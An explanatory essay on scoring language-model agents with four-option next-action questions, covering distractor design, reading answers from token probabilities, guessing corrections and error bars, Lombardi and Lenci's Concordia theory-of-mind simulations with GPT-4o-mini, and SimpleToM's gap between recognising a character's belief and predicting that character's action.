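# Measuring what simulated agents do with multiple-choice questions

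## How an agent's next action becomes a four-option question

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to choose its actions. Software gives the model a description of the current situation, the model answers with an action, and the software carries it out and feeds the result back. Agents can book flights, repair code or play the part of people. Researchers put several agents that play people into a simulated town or household to see what they do together. In such a simulation, called a generative agent-based model, language models play the agents and usually also decide what happens in the world.

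*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes Concordia, a software library for building these simulations. An agent in Concordia receives observations and states in plain English what it tries to do, for example "Alex makes breakfast". A game master, named after the storyteller in tabletop role-playing games, determines whether the attempt succeeds and tells the agents what they can now observe. The prompt for an agent's action ends with a question about what that agent will do next.

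A free response, meaning an action that the model writes itself with no list to choose from, is hard to mark because it has no single right wording. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally describes marking as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. In ordinary language, that set is usually too large to write down. A multiple-choice question avoids this problem because the tester takes one correct answer, adds a few wrong ones, and counts a pick as right only if it is the chosen correct answer. This makes marking trivial, but, as Chandak and colleagues point out, the model no longer has to produce a right answer, only to separate one from some particular wrong ones.

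### A question from a kitchen

Suppose Dana is mixing pancake batter in the simulation. Her brother Leo wants the pancakes to turn out well. An hour ago, while Dana was out of the house, he smelled the milk and found it sour. Dana says, "Could you pass me the milk?" What will Leo most likely do next?

- A. Leo hands Dana the carton.
- B. Leo tells Dana that the milk is sour.
- C. Leo pours Dana a glass of water.
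- D. Leo locks his bicycle.

This is a next-action question, which describes a situation and asks which of several listed actions an agent will take. Option B is the answer key, the option scored as correct, and the other three are distractors. A real Leo might do something that isn't listed, such as tipping the milk down the sink or offering to go to the shop. A model answering freely might write either of those, but here it can only choose from the four options.

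Option A is wrong only because of what Leo knows. Without the sentence about the smell, A becomes the expected action. The shortened scene is an alternative scenario, a version of the situation in which a changed fact makes a different action right.

Distractors like A are one kind among several, and the kind matters for what a right pick is worth. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, saw this with school mathematics problems. When they used wrong answers that other models had actually given as distractors, models' multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.859 with their free-response scores. With random numbers from the neighbourhood of the right answer, the correlation fell to 0.705. For next-action questions, authors get distractors from these sources:

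- A person or a model writes them for the purpose (the glass of water).
- The authors spoil a copy of the answer key ("Leo tells Dana that the butter is sour").
- They borrow the answer to an unrelated question (the bicycle).
- They take the expected action from an alternative scenario (the carton).

A model that picks the carton has chosen what Leo would do if he had never smelled the milk, so the error shows that the model failed to use the fact that he smelled it. Picking the bicycle is also an error, but it doesn't show which fact the model failed to use.

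### Predicting a character and playing one

Researchers use next-action questions in two ways. In prediction, the model reads about Leo and picks the action he would take. The scene stops there, and the researcher compares the pick with the answer key. In enactment, the model plays Leo, and its pick becomes what Leo does. Lombardi and Lenci (2025) use enactment in *Doing Things with Words*. Within Concordia, the model picks one of four actions, and the game master continues the simulation from that action.

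Prediction and enactment can use identically worded questions, which makes them easy to confuse, but a wrong answer means something different in each. A model that predicts A is mistaken about Leo, whereas a model that enacts A makes Leo hand over sour milk, and the simulation continues with ruined batter. In enactment, there is no other Leo for the model to be wrong about, so "accuracy" measures agreement with what the researchers expect a sensible person in Leo's position to do. That is worth knowing if the simulation is supposed to resemble people. Mistakes also carry forward in enactment because every later observation depends on the earlier choice, whereas a prediction test can start each question afresh.

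### Reading off the answer

The most obvious way to get the model's answer is to let it write a reply and look for the letter. A researcher can also get the answer without having the model write anything. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so the researcher can compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply and pick the most likely.

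Suppose the model responds to the kitchen question by giving B a probability of 0.48, A 0.24, C 0.06 and D 0.02, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words. Dividing each by their total of 0.80 gives 60%, 30%, 7.5% and 2.5%. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses this kind of rescaling to simulate survey respondents, starting from the 20 most probable first tokens. If the simulation always enacts the most probable option, Leo warns his sister every time. If it instead draws an option at random in proportion to the rescaled probabilities, he hands her the carton in about three runs out of ten.

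*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that reading the first token can go wrong. The model may be about to write a full sentence such as "I believe the answer is A", so its most probable first token isn't an option letter. Or it may begin with "A" as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C", which would be misread as choosing option A.

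*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two readings, the written answer and the most probable letter, in six chat models. On MMLU, a large exam-style test, they differed on 9% of questions for the most consistent model and 51% for the least consistent, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. That model's rate was 66% on opinion questions, partly because it often declined to answer in writing. These models are old, and the rate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was only 13% on MMLU, so the exact rates are probably a poor guide to current systems. The reason for the gap still applies to any model that tends to start with a preamble.

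Researchers can also ignore the letters and compute the probability of each option's full text. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) compares this with scoring the labels and finds that the results depend on the method. Full-text scoring needs some correction for length, because the probability of a longer option is a product of more terms and so tends to be lower.

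The model's provider often determines whether a study can use option probabilities or only the letter the model writes. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning built on fables, could use probabilities for open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, but had to rely on the written letter for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models in its comparison.

### Why researchers like the format

The main advantage of the four-option format is that nobody has to judge the answer. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses the same questions in multiple-choice and short-answer formats. For multiple choice, a program compares one letter with the recorded one. For short answers, the program first checks whether the response exactly matches the recorded answer. If it doesn't, three model judges (language models that grade free responses) decide whether the two agree, and the researchers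 drop the trial if the judges reach no consensus. Those are factual questions, and a free-form action such as "Leo mentions that he wouldn't use that milk" would be harder to judge.

Four-option questions can also be much faster to run than free-response questions. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen1.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a machine with three graphics cards, the free-response run took 7 hours, while the four-option run took 13 minutes, making it about 32 times faster. The four-option run was faster because the model processed each prompt once and the program looked up four probabilities, so the model didn't have to write any text.

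That ratio doesn't carry over to models that reason in writing before they answer. Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models on two benchmarks and found that multiple choice cost no less than free responses checked by a second model against a reference answer. With some checking models, it was more expensive. The models wrote more when they saw options because they tended to solve the problem first and then, if their answer was missing from the list, go back over it or work through the options one by one. The same applies to agents that deliberate before acting, so multiple choice makes their answers easier to mark but does little to reduce the cost of testing them.

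The format also has a known chance level, since a program picking at random among four options would score 25%, whereas free responses have no such baseline. Different models choose from the same list, so their scores can be compared directly. An experimenter can also keep the four options fixed while changing a single fact in the scene. If the model switches from B to A when the sour smell is removed, the smell is the natural explanation, provided repeated runs have ruled out luck. I think this control is the best argument for using the format to study what agents take into account.

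In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber accept that multiple choice is popular because it is simple, but they argue for reform, partly because the format tests generation poorly and doesn't match how people use LLMs. The first problem applies to agents because they usually generate their next step.

### From picks to a score

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picks the answer key. With 120 right out of 200, accuracy A is 0.60. What that is worth depends on the number of options k. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, gives the plain version of the point: a score of 0.5 demonstrates nothing where chance is 1/2, and does demonstrate something where chance is 1/4. The usual remedy is the correction for guessing:

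corrected score = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for chance turns a score of 60% on four-option questions into (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47. A score at chance becomes 0, a perfect score stays 1, and a score below chance becomes negative. *MuseBench* (2026), a test on films, games and other arts, applies the same correction to its single-answer questions.

The formula is much older than language models. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) gives the version that schools used, R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers and k the number of options per question. With 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, the score is 120 − 80/3, or 93.3 points out of 200, which is 0.47 again. The reasoning is that a candidate either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all the options, so every three wrong answers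 on a four-option test imply one lucky right answer.

Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called that assumption "usually totally implausible". In the kitchen question, a model that ignores what Leo knows can still rule out the water and the bicycle, which have nothing to do with Dana's request, and guess between the other two options. Over many such questions it will score 50%, which the correction turns into 0.33, but 50% is the right baseline for testing whether a model tracks Leo's knowledge. If the same model always follows the literal request and picks the carton, it scores 0%, which becomes −0.33, though its understanding of the scene is no worse than when it guesses. A preference for one letter, or a correct answer whose wording stands out, can also shift the score.

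A corrected score also does not estimate what the model would do without a list of options. A corrected 0.47, for example, does not mean that the model would write the expected action in 47% of scenes. Frary states that such scores do not approximate results on a comparable fill-in-the-blank test, because people recognise answers they could not have produced.

Then there is luck in the choice of questions. If p is the observed accuracy and n the number of independent questions, the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the one that endless similar questions would give, is

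√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 60% score on 200 questions is 3.5 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error with every score, and multiplies it by 1.96 to get a 95% interval, here about 53% to 67%. Smaller tests give wider intervals. A model that gets 14 of 40 questions right scores 35%, but its interval runs from about 20% to 50%, which includes the 25% expected from chance. Correcting for guessing does not help, because with four options it increases both the error and the score's distance from chance by a third.

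Even these intervals are too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results and found that nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. When the score is 0% or 100%, the formula gives an error of zero, which can't be right. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20.

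A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing test results, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller suggests averaging the scores of several answers to each question or, where the model answers without written reasoning, using the probability of the correct letter as the score. In the kitchen example, a rescaled probability of 60% for B would then earn 0.6 points instead of 1.

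The standard error formula assumes that questions are independent, which is a particular problem for next-action tests because they often include several versions of one scene. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Suppose 200 questions consist of 40 scenes in five versions each. If the model gets all versions of a scene right or all of them wrong, there are only 40 independent observations, and the standard error is 7.7 points instead of 3.5. Accounting for shared scenes can also make the standard error smaller. A model that always hands over the carton is right where Leo knows nothing about the milk and wrong where he does, so its right and wrong answers partly offset each other within each scene. Its average score then varies little between scenes, even though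 the model ignores the one fact that changes between versions.

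## A theory-of-mind simulation in Concordia

What Leo does next in the kitchen depends on what he knows about the milk. It could also depend on what he thinks Dana knows, because her request for the milk would mean something else if she had smelled it too. Lombardi and Lenci, of the University of Pisa, built their Concordia simulations around this kind of dependence to find out whether an agent run by a language model shows theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want and use it to predict or explain what they do.

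Many earlier tests of theory of mind in language models present a story and a question about what a character believes or means. Lombardi and Lenci see two weaknesses in these tests. The classic stories were probably in the models' training data, so a model may give the familiar answer without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. The model also reads the whole story, so a tester can't easily tell whether its answer reflects what the character believes or everything the model has read. Lombardi and Lenci therefore asked for an action instead of a meaning and gave each character a separate memory.

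### How a Concordia agent comes to choose from a list

An agent in Concordia has a long-term memory of what has happened to it. The full record would soon be too long for the model to process at once, so the software retrieves some entries and condenses them. In the design Vezhnevets and colleagues describe, separate components each add a passage to the prompt. For example, one covers who the agent is, another its plan, and another its recent observations and the time. A simulation of an economy might add a component for the agent's possessions.

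After each attempted action, the game master writes an event statement, a short text recording what happened in the simulated world. It also tracks quantities that matter to the experiment, such as each agent's money, and can stop an agent from spending more than it has. The agents' new observations enter their memories, and the loop starts again.

Since all of this is text, Lombardi and Lenci could make their agents choose from a list by adding the options after the question at the end of the prompt. Each of their simulations has two characters, a speaker and a listener, who share some background. Each character also has a private memory containing goals, a location and beliefs, and a partly random personality. A series of observations leads up to a final remark by the speaker, and the model then picks what each character does. Concordia calls the model separately for each character, so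 the listener's prompt draws on the listener's memory and not the speaker's.

### One request, five states of knowledge

Each final remark can be read literally or non-literally. Some are indirect speech acts, sentences that perform one act by way of another. "It is cold here" describes the room, but a listener can take it as a request to turn on the heater. The study includes indirect requests, suggestions, refusals and threats. Other remarks are ironic, including sarcasm, hyperbole and rhetorical questions. Lombardi and Lenci wrote the scenes by hand, except for some requests, which come from an earlier psychology experiment.

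The worked example is the remark "Can you open the window?" when the window's handle is broken. The remark can be a request to open the window or a literal question about whether anyone can. Across the five tasks, the remark and the broken handle stay the same, but who knows about the handle changes.

| Task | Speaker knows about the handle | Listener knows about the handle | Listener has information about the speaker's belief | Expected action of the listener |
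|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Says that the window can't be opened |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Tries to open the window |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Says that the window can't be opened |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Says that the window can't be opened |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Answers the literal question |

In Task 1, the speaker thinks that the window works and wants it open. The listener knows that it doesn't work and should say so. In Task 2, the listener is the one who thinks that the window works, and should try to open it. In Task 3, both know about the handle, but the listener doesn't know what the speaker knows, so Lombardi and Lenci expect the same reply as in Task 1.

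Tasks 4 and 5 repeat Tasks 1 and 3 but add a second-order belief to the listener's memory. This is a belief about what someone else believes, such as "Mark knows that Kyle knows that the window is broken". Lombardi and Lenci don't state the expected action for Task 4, but it should be the same as for Task 1, which it extends. In Task 5 the listener knows that the speaker knows about the broken handle, so the remark can hardly be an ordinary request. Lombardi and Lenci take it to mean that the speaker wants to know whether the window will open anyway.

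The design adapts the false-belief task from developmental psychology. In a well-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look. The right answer depends on Sally's belief, which the child knows is false. The window scene is less direct, because Task 5 is the only task where the expected action depends on what the listener thinks the speaker knows. In the other four, the listener's own knowledge of the handle is enough to determine the expected action.

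### Distractors from the other versions

The model chooses among four actions, which Lombardi and Lenci took from the different versions of the simulation, so the distractors are of the same kind as the carton of milk in the kitchen question. The window example has only three distinct actions for the listener: saying that the window can't be opened, trying to open it, and answering the literal question. Lombardi and Lenci don't explain the fourth option. It may be an action for the speaker, since the model also has to choose for the speaker.

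Such a list has no absurd options for a model to rule out, and a wrong pick can reveal which belief the model assumed. If the listener in Task 1 tries to open the window, the model has made it act like someone who hasn't heard about the handle, even though that fact is in the listener's memory. The model didn't use the fact, perhaps because people usually respond to "Can you open the window?" by opening it. If the listener in Task 5 explains that the window can't be opened, as though this were news, the model may have treated the speaker as uninformed, even though a memory states that the speaker already knows.

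Task 2 is harder to interpret. Suppose the listener says that the window can't be opened. If the model had read the whole story, this would be the classic false-belief error, in which the model has a character act on knowledge that only the reader has. Here the listener's memory contains nothing about the obstacle, but one of the answer options is to say that the window can't be opened. This distractor hints to the model at the fact that the design hides from the listener. An agent composing its own action would have no reason to think of a broken handle.

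A single wrong answer is weak evidence in any of these cases, because a model that picks at random also chooses revealing distractors. Over 40 four-option questions, it would make about 30 errors, about ten on each distractor. If 22 of another model's 30 errors fell on the same distractor, that would be good evidence of a particular mistaken assumption. Even then, one option can fit several states of knowledge. The option that the window can't be opened is right in three of the five tasks, so choosing it in Task 5 doesn't show which of those three situations the model's answer reflects. SimpleToM avoids this ambiguity because it has two options, one for each state of knowledge.

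Lombardi and Lenci report the percentage of correct picks but not how often the model chose each distractor. This omits the most useful information their options could provide. They published their logs and code, so other researchers could still count the distractor choices.

### What a listener scores without a theory of mind

A listener who always answers that the window can't be opened, whatever anyone knows, is right in Tasks 1, 3 and 4 and wrong in Task 2. If Task 5 has a separate answer key, this listener averages 3/5, or 60%, over the five tasks without paying attention to anything.

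The two answers to Task 5 may not differ in substance, though. The speaker wants to know whether the window will open despite the broken handle. If it won't, the truthful answer is no, which also tells the speaker that the window can't be opened. Lombardi and Lenci did intend a distinct action, since their diagram of the tasks highlights one that fits only the literal interpretation. But the options could differ only in phrasing, such as a plain "no" and an explanation about the handle. If so, a reasonable person could defend either, and a grader who accepted both would mark the fixed answer correct on four of the five tasks, or 80%.

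Other simple rules do better or worse, as the following calculation shows for the window scene.

| Listener's rule | Tasks 1, 3 and 4 | Task 2 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Always tries to open the window | 0% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Always says that it can't be opened | 100% | 0% | 0% or 100% | 60% or 80% |
| Considers only its own knowledge of the handle | 100% | 100% | 0% or 100% | 80% or 100% |

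The last rule describes an agent with no theory of mind. If the agent knows the handle is broken, it says the window can't be opened. Otherwise, it tries to open the window. The agent ignores what the speaker believes and still scores at least 80%. This is a problem because Lombardi and Lenci adopt a principle from psychology that simpler mental processes should not be able to explain success on a theory-of-mind task. They argue that the listener must first infer what the speaker means, but in Task 1, "No, the handle is broken" answers both the literal question and the request.

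Recognising the request doesn't necessarily require thinking about beliefs, either. Lenci (2024) makes this point about "Could you pass me the salt?" in *I don't Believe they Reason about Beliefs*, a set of lecture slides on related experiments. Such phrases are so conventional that hearers can take them as requests by default. "Can you open the window?" follows the same pattern.

These percentages hold for the full set of simulations only if the other scenes have the same arrangement of answer keys. Lombardi and Lenci work through only the window scene, and a threat or a sarcastic compliment might call for a different set of responses. Still, 25% is the wrong baseline for at least this scene. Paired scoring, which gives credit only when a model answers correctly in every version of the same scenario, would be stricter. The fixed answer would score zero because it always fails Task 2, and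 so would an agent that considers only its own knowledge, provided that Task 5 does have its own answer key.

### What GPT-4o-mini picked

The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model from OpenAI. Lombardi and Lenci extracted the action that the model wrote for each agent and compared it with the expected one. They report the percentages correct by task and type of remark only in a bar chart, but describe a "consistently low accuracy" across tasks and types of remark. They see no clear pattern across the tasks and no significant difference between tasks with and without second-order beliefs. Telling the listener what the speaker believed did not noticeably improve accuracy.

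They conclude from this that the model doesn't attribute beliefs to others, and that its answers don't reflect any similar process. They also take the result as support for the memorization hypothesis, the view that models do well on familiar theory-of-mind tests by using statistical patterns in their training data.

A model that lacked theory of mind but used the listener's own memory would do very well on Tasks 1 to 4 of the window scene. A model that always gave the same reply would score near 100% on some tasks and near zero on others. GPT-4o-mini's scores are low and roughly even across tasks, so they fit neither of these simple rules. They look more like the result of choosing answers with little connection to the facts in the scene, which is a more basic failure than misjudging what another person believes. The model may have ignored the memories, or followed some feature of the options'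 wording or order. The prompt may also have buried the decisive fact among personality traits and other background. Counting how often the model chose each wrong answer might separate these explanations, which the percentages correct can't do.

A high score would have been just as hard to interpret, because an agent could reach 80% by consulting only its own knowledge. Lombardi and Lenci single out a more informative comparison, between Tasks 3 and 5. Both characters know about the handle in both tasks, and only the listener's information about the speaker differs. A model that switched actions between these tasks would be responding to that information.

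### The consequences of the chosen actions

In the second phase, Lombardi and Lenci let the simulation continue from the chosen actions. GPT-4o-mini, now acting as game master, reasoned in writing about what each action had caused, then wrote an event statement. A Concordia component called Direct Effect Externality then prompted the model to determine whether and how the event affected either character. It separated effects the character would know about from those the character wouldn't.

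GPT-4o-mini then judged its own output. It received a summary of the original scene, the attempted action and the effect, and rated how well they fitted together. It was instructed to give scores from 1 to 5 for social understanding, appropriateness, insight, completeness and consistency with the action, combined into a single number. The rating had to be 0 if the game master had found no effect on a character. Two expert annotators then checked the ratings.

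The highest average rating was 2.11 out of 5. Lombardi and Lenci attribute the low ratings to a narrow focus on the most recent text. In one logged example, a character believes that someone notices his sister. This belief appears in the model's reasoning but is lost when the game master condenses observations and actions into an event statement, so the resulting effect no longer fits the scene. Any simulation that passes information along in summaries could plausibly have this weakness. The loss has little to do with the four options, since it occurs after the agent has acted.

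The average is hard to use as a measure of the game master's skill. If the listener has already made a senseless choice, even a perfectly logical consequence may not fit the original scene, so errors from the first phase can lower the ratings in the second. Zeros for cases without an effect could also lower the average. The chart gives the share of these cases separately, which suggests that the averages leave them out. If the averages include them, some effects could be fairly coherent even with a mean of 2.11.

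Lombardi and Lenci acknowledge that letting a model grade itself risks circular reasoning. They found that the model's ratings agreed better with human judgement than its generated effects did, and suggest that judging a finished text is easier for it than working out consequences. That is possible, but two annotators provide little evidence of how reliable the human judgements were.

### How far the result reaches

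Lombardi and Lenci refer to GPT-4 in their abstract, but they tested only GPT-4o-mini, and they list this as a limitation of the study. They queried the model on 22 November 2024 and presented the work at an Italian computational linguistics conference in September 2025. A weak result from a small 2024 model doesn't show what GPT-4 would have done, and we can infer very little from it about the models of late 2026.

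They said they used only this model because Concordia did not yet support open models, but the library's release history suggests that it did. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), a copy of the developers' release notes, Concordia gained support for Mistral's models in June 2024. In September it added a connection to Together AI, a hosting service, through which it could run Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. They could therefore probably have compared several models, though these connections were new and the developers were still fixing them that autumn.

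The number of scenes behind each result is also uncertain. Lombardi and Lenci give a total of 200 simulations, with eight scenes for each type of remark and 40 for each task. Those figures imply five types of remark, but they list seven, and their chart has eight categories because it separates the requests from the earlier experiment. Eight scenes in each of eight categories would make 64 per task and 320 in all. If the total of 200 is right and the categories are equal in size, each bar in the chart represents five scenes. Lenci's slides have five categories of indirect speech act and three of irony, so the figure of 40 may cover the speech acts alone.

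With either count, the individual bars are very imprecise. For a model that is right 25% of the time, the standard error with eight questions is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 8) ≈ 0.153

or about 15 percentage points. With five questions it is 19 points. Blind guessing on eight questions yields no correct answers about 10% of the time, and at least four correct answers, which is 50% or more, about 11% of the time. In a chart with 40 such bars, one for each category in each task, luck alone would put about four at zero and another four or five at 50% or higher. Differences between, say, sarcasm and threats within one task are therefore not worth interpreting.

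Estimates for whole tasks are somewhat more precise. The standard error for 40 questions at the same accuracy is just under 7 points, so two tasks would have to differ by about 19 points to exceed the usual 95% margin. The margin is about 12 points when comparing the three tasks without second-order beliefs with the two that include them. These figures are only a rough guide because they treat all questions as independent, although the same scenes recur in every task. They do mean that "no significant difference" is compatible with a moderate benefit from telling the listener what the speaker believes, but less compatible with a very large one.

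The order of the options could also affect the score. If the order was fixed, a model that preferred the first option would score high or low depending on which action came first. If Concordia shuffled the list each time, the same preference would pull the score towards 25%. Lombardi and Lenci don't mention shuffling. The release notes record a new setting for randomising an agent's choices in August 2025, nine months after the experiment, but the earlier software could have shuffled every list or none.

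The experiment also has no free-response condition, even though Concordia agents ordinarily write their actions freely. An agent with the same memories might have written "Mark points at the broken handle" and then failed to recognise the matching option, or it might have done worse without a list of options. Running the same scenes in both formats would have shown how much of the failure came from the multiple-choice format.

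No people took part as characters either, so the expected actions rest on the authors' judgement. That is hardly controversial for Task 1. In Task 3, though, some people might assume that the speaker has noticed the handle and treat the remark as a real question or a joke. The assumption would be correct, because the speaker does know about the handle, but a listener who made it would still lose the point. If a fifth of human participants responded that way, a realistic agent should score at most about 80% on the task.

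*What Do You Mean?* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025), a companion study by the same authors, included some of the checks that the simulations lack. It tested how beliefs in a story affect a model's interpretation of indirect speech acts and irony. Lenci's slides on it describe answers from 360 people, in 12 groups of 30, and two controls, one that asks the question without any story and one that asks it after a neutral story. If a model interprets "Can you open the window?" as a request just as often without the story, its correct answers are no evidence that it used the beliefs in the story. Lombardi and Lenci concluded that the models sometimes understood the speaker's intention, but not by reasoning about beliefs. The human answers can't serve as a baseline for the Concordia scenes, because the task was to choose an interpretation, not an action.

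There is also evidence from a different method that a larger model in the same family had trouble with beliefs. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o has a coherent model of how mental states cause behaviour. They compared its predictions of what people will do, given certain beliefs and desires, with the beliefs and desires it infers from what people did. A coherent model should produce matching answers in both directions, and they concluded that GPT-4o lacks one. This makes Lombardi and Lenci's general suspicion about models of that period more credible, but it doesn't justify the inference from their own scores.

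The experiment supports a narrower conclusion: GPT-4o-mini, given separate memories for each character and four plausible actions, often failed to choose the action the authors expected. Adding explicit second-order beliefs to the memories did not improve its choices much. Anyone planning to use that model in Concordia to play people with different knowledge had good reason to check whether those differences affected its choices at all. The memorization hypothesis needs other evidence, because the study does not compare familiar scenes with equivalent unfamiliar ones. The study also does not establish that beliefs in particular were the problem, because an agent can get much of the window scene right without considering the other person.

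### Later simulations and newer models

Later work with Concordia has moved towards judging agents by what they achieve. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a 2024 contest in which agents had to reach mutual gains in situations ranging from negotiation to collective action. They found that the agents fell well short of what reliable cooperation requires, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Scoring gains removes the need for an answer key for each action, but a poor result in a negotiation doesn't show which belief an agent got wrong, whereas a well-chosen distractor can.

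Researchers can also test simulated people by checking whether they reproduce the results of experiments with real people. Cross, Haber and Yamins did this for social dilemmas, situations in which individual and group interests conflict. They compared several designs for agents in a generative agent-based model and found that both individual personas and theory-of-mind capabilities were essential. They checked the agents against two well-known human studies before using them to simulate new conditions. The human results gave them a standard for judging the agents, whereas Lombardi and Lenci had to set a standard by their own judgement. In their review of the field, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) treat the link between simulated and real behaviour as the field's main unsolved problem.

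Newer models have done much better on at least one theory-of-mind test that requires action. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, developed the test with the University of Cambridge and Google for a 2026 workshop. The model has to act in a way that influences what other agents conclude, instead of answering questions about a story. GPT-5 outperformed the human participants. The task differs too much from the window scenes to predict how newer models would score on them, but GPT-5's result means that GPT-4o-mini's failure shouldn't be treated as a lasting limit of language models.

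## Two options, one for each state of knowledge

A next-action question avoids the ambiguity of the window scene if its only two options are what the character would do if they knew a certain fact and what they would do if they didn't. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses this design in a test of 1,147 short stories.

### A can of mouldy chips

Each story has two sentences. In one of them, the chips in a can of Pringles are mouldy, and Mary takes the can from the supermarket shelf to the cashier. Three questions follow:

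- Is Mary likely to be aware that the chips are mouldy? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The story doesn't mention what Mary can see. Gu and colleagues avoided words such as "notice" and "believe", so a model has to infer that shoppers can't see inside a closed can. Paying is the uninformed action, which Mary would take only if she didn't know about the mould. Reporting the mould is the informed action. It would be the right answer if she did know, so it is the same kind of distractor as the carton of sour milk.

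Language models wrote 3,600 stories of this type, each with both actions. Three people then checked every story, and Gu and colleagues dropped a story if any checker objected. Among other things, the checkers had to agree that the character would take the uninformed action only when unaware of the fact and the informed action only when aware of it. About a third of the stories passed. This check is essential with only two options, because the correct answer would be open to dispute if Mary might take the same action whether or not she knew the fact.

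### Recognising a belief and predicting an action

Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, adding newer ones such as GPT-5 for the 2026 conference version. Random guessing would score 50% on each of the three questions.

| Model | Mental state | Next action | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
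| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Every model in the table nearly always answered that the character didn't know the fact, but did worse at predicting what the character would do. GPT-4o-mini, the model Lombardi and Lenci used, may have had the same difficulty in their simulations, where it had to use a character's knowledge without being asked about it.

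The judgement scores are so low that the question's wording might be to blame, since "reasonable" could mean "sensible given the mould". Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings on three models, including asking whether the character was wrong to act that way, and no score exceeded 30%. People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories were much more consistent across the three types of question.

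GPT-5's weakness on next actions is unlikely to come from trouble with false beliefs as such. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 put almost 100% probability on the container where a character wrongly believed an object to be. *DialToM* (2026) notes a gap similar to SimpleToM's in another benchmark, RecToM.

Scores for newer models are less informative. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports 49.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and 67.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 891 SimpleToM questions. These figures pool the question types, so a model could score 49.7% with near-perfect recognition and very poor prediction. None of the 12 models compared is among the strongest of late 2026, so the results don't show whether the strongest models still have the gap.

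### Why 28.9% is not a guess

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) examined the gap between scores on mental states and scores on next actions in three small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on mental states and 28.9% on next actions. Its overall score was 51.5%, which looks like guessing.

A model that guessed at random would score close to 50% on the next-action questions. With 1,147 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a guesser would rarely score outside the range from 47% to 53%. Llama scored 28.9%, about 21 points below chance. Since each question has only two options, it must have picked the informed action, the one that fits the hidden fact, in the other 71.1% of stories, or about 816 times. Its answers therefore carry information about which option is correct, since reversing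 them all would give a fairly good score.

In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) found that several models scored below chance when they had to infer beliefs from actions. They likewise concluded that the models reliably attributed the wrong belief.

The score alone doesn't show why the model chooses the action that depends on the hidden fact. The model may treat the character as knowing everything in the story. It may also match words, because "report the moldy chips" repeats the word "moldy" from the story and "pay for the chips" doesn't. Or training may have made the model prefer cautious actions, and informed actions are often cautious.

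An example from GPT-4o fits the idea that the model answers as if the character had the information given to the model. Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would mainly be concerned about safety. It predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. The correct option in the answer key was that the neighbour would offer to help carry the box. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly answered that the neighbour didn't know about the snake.

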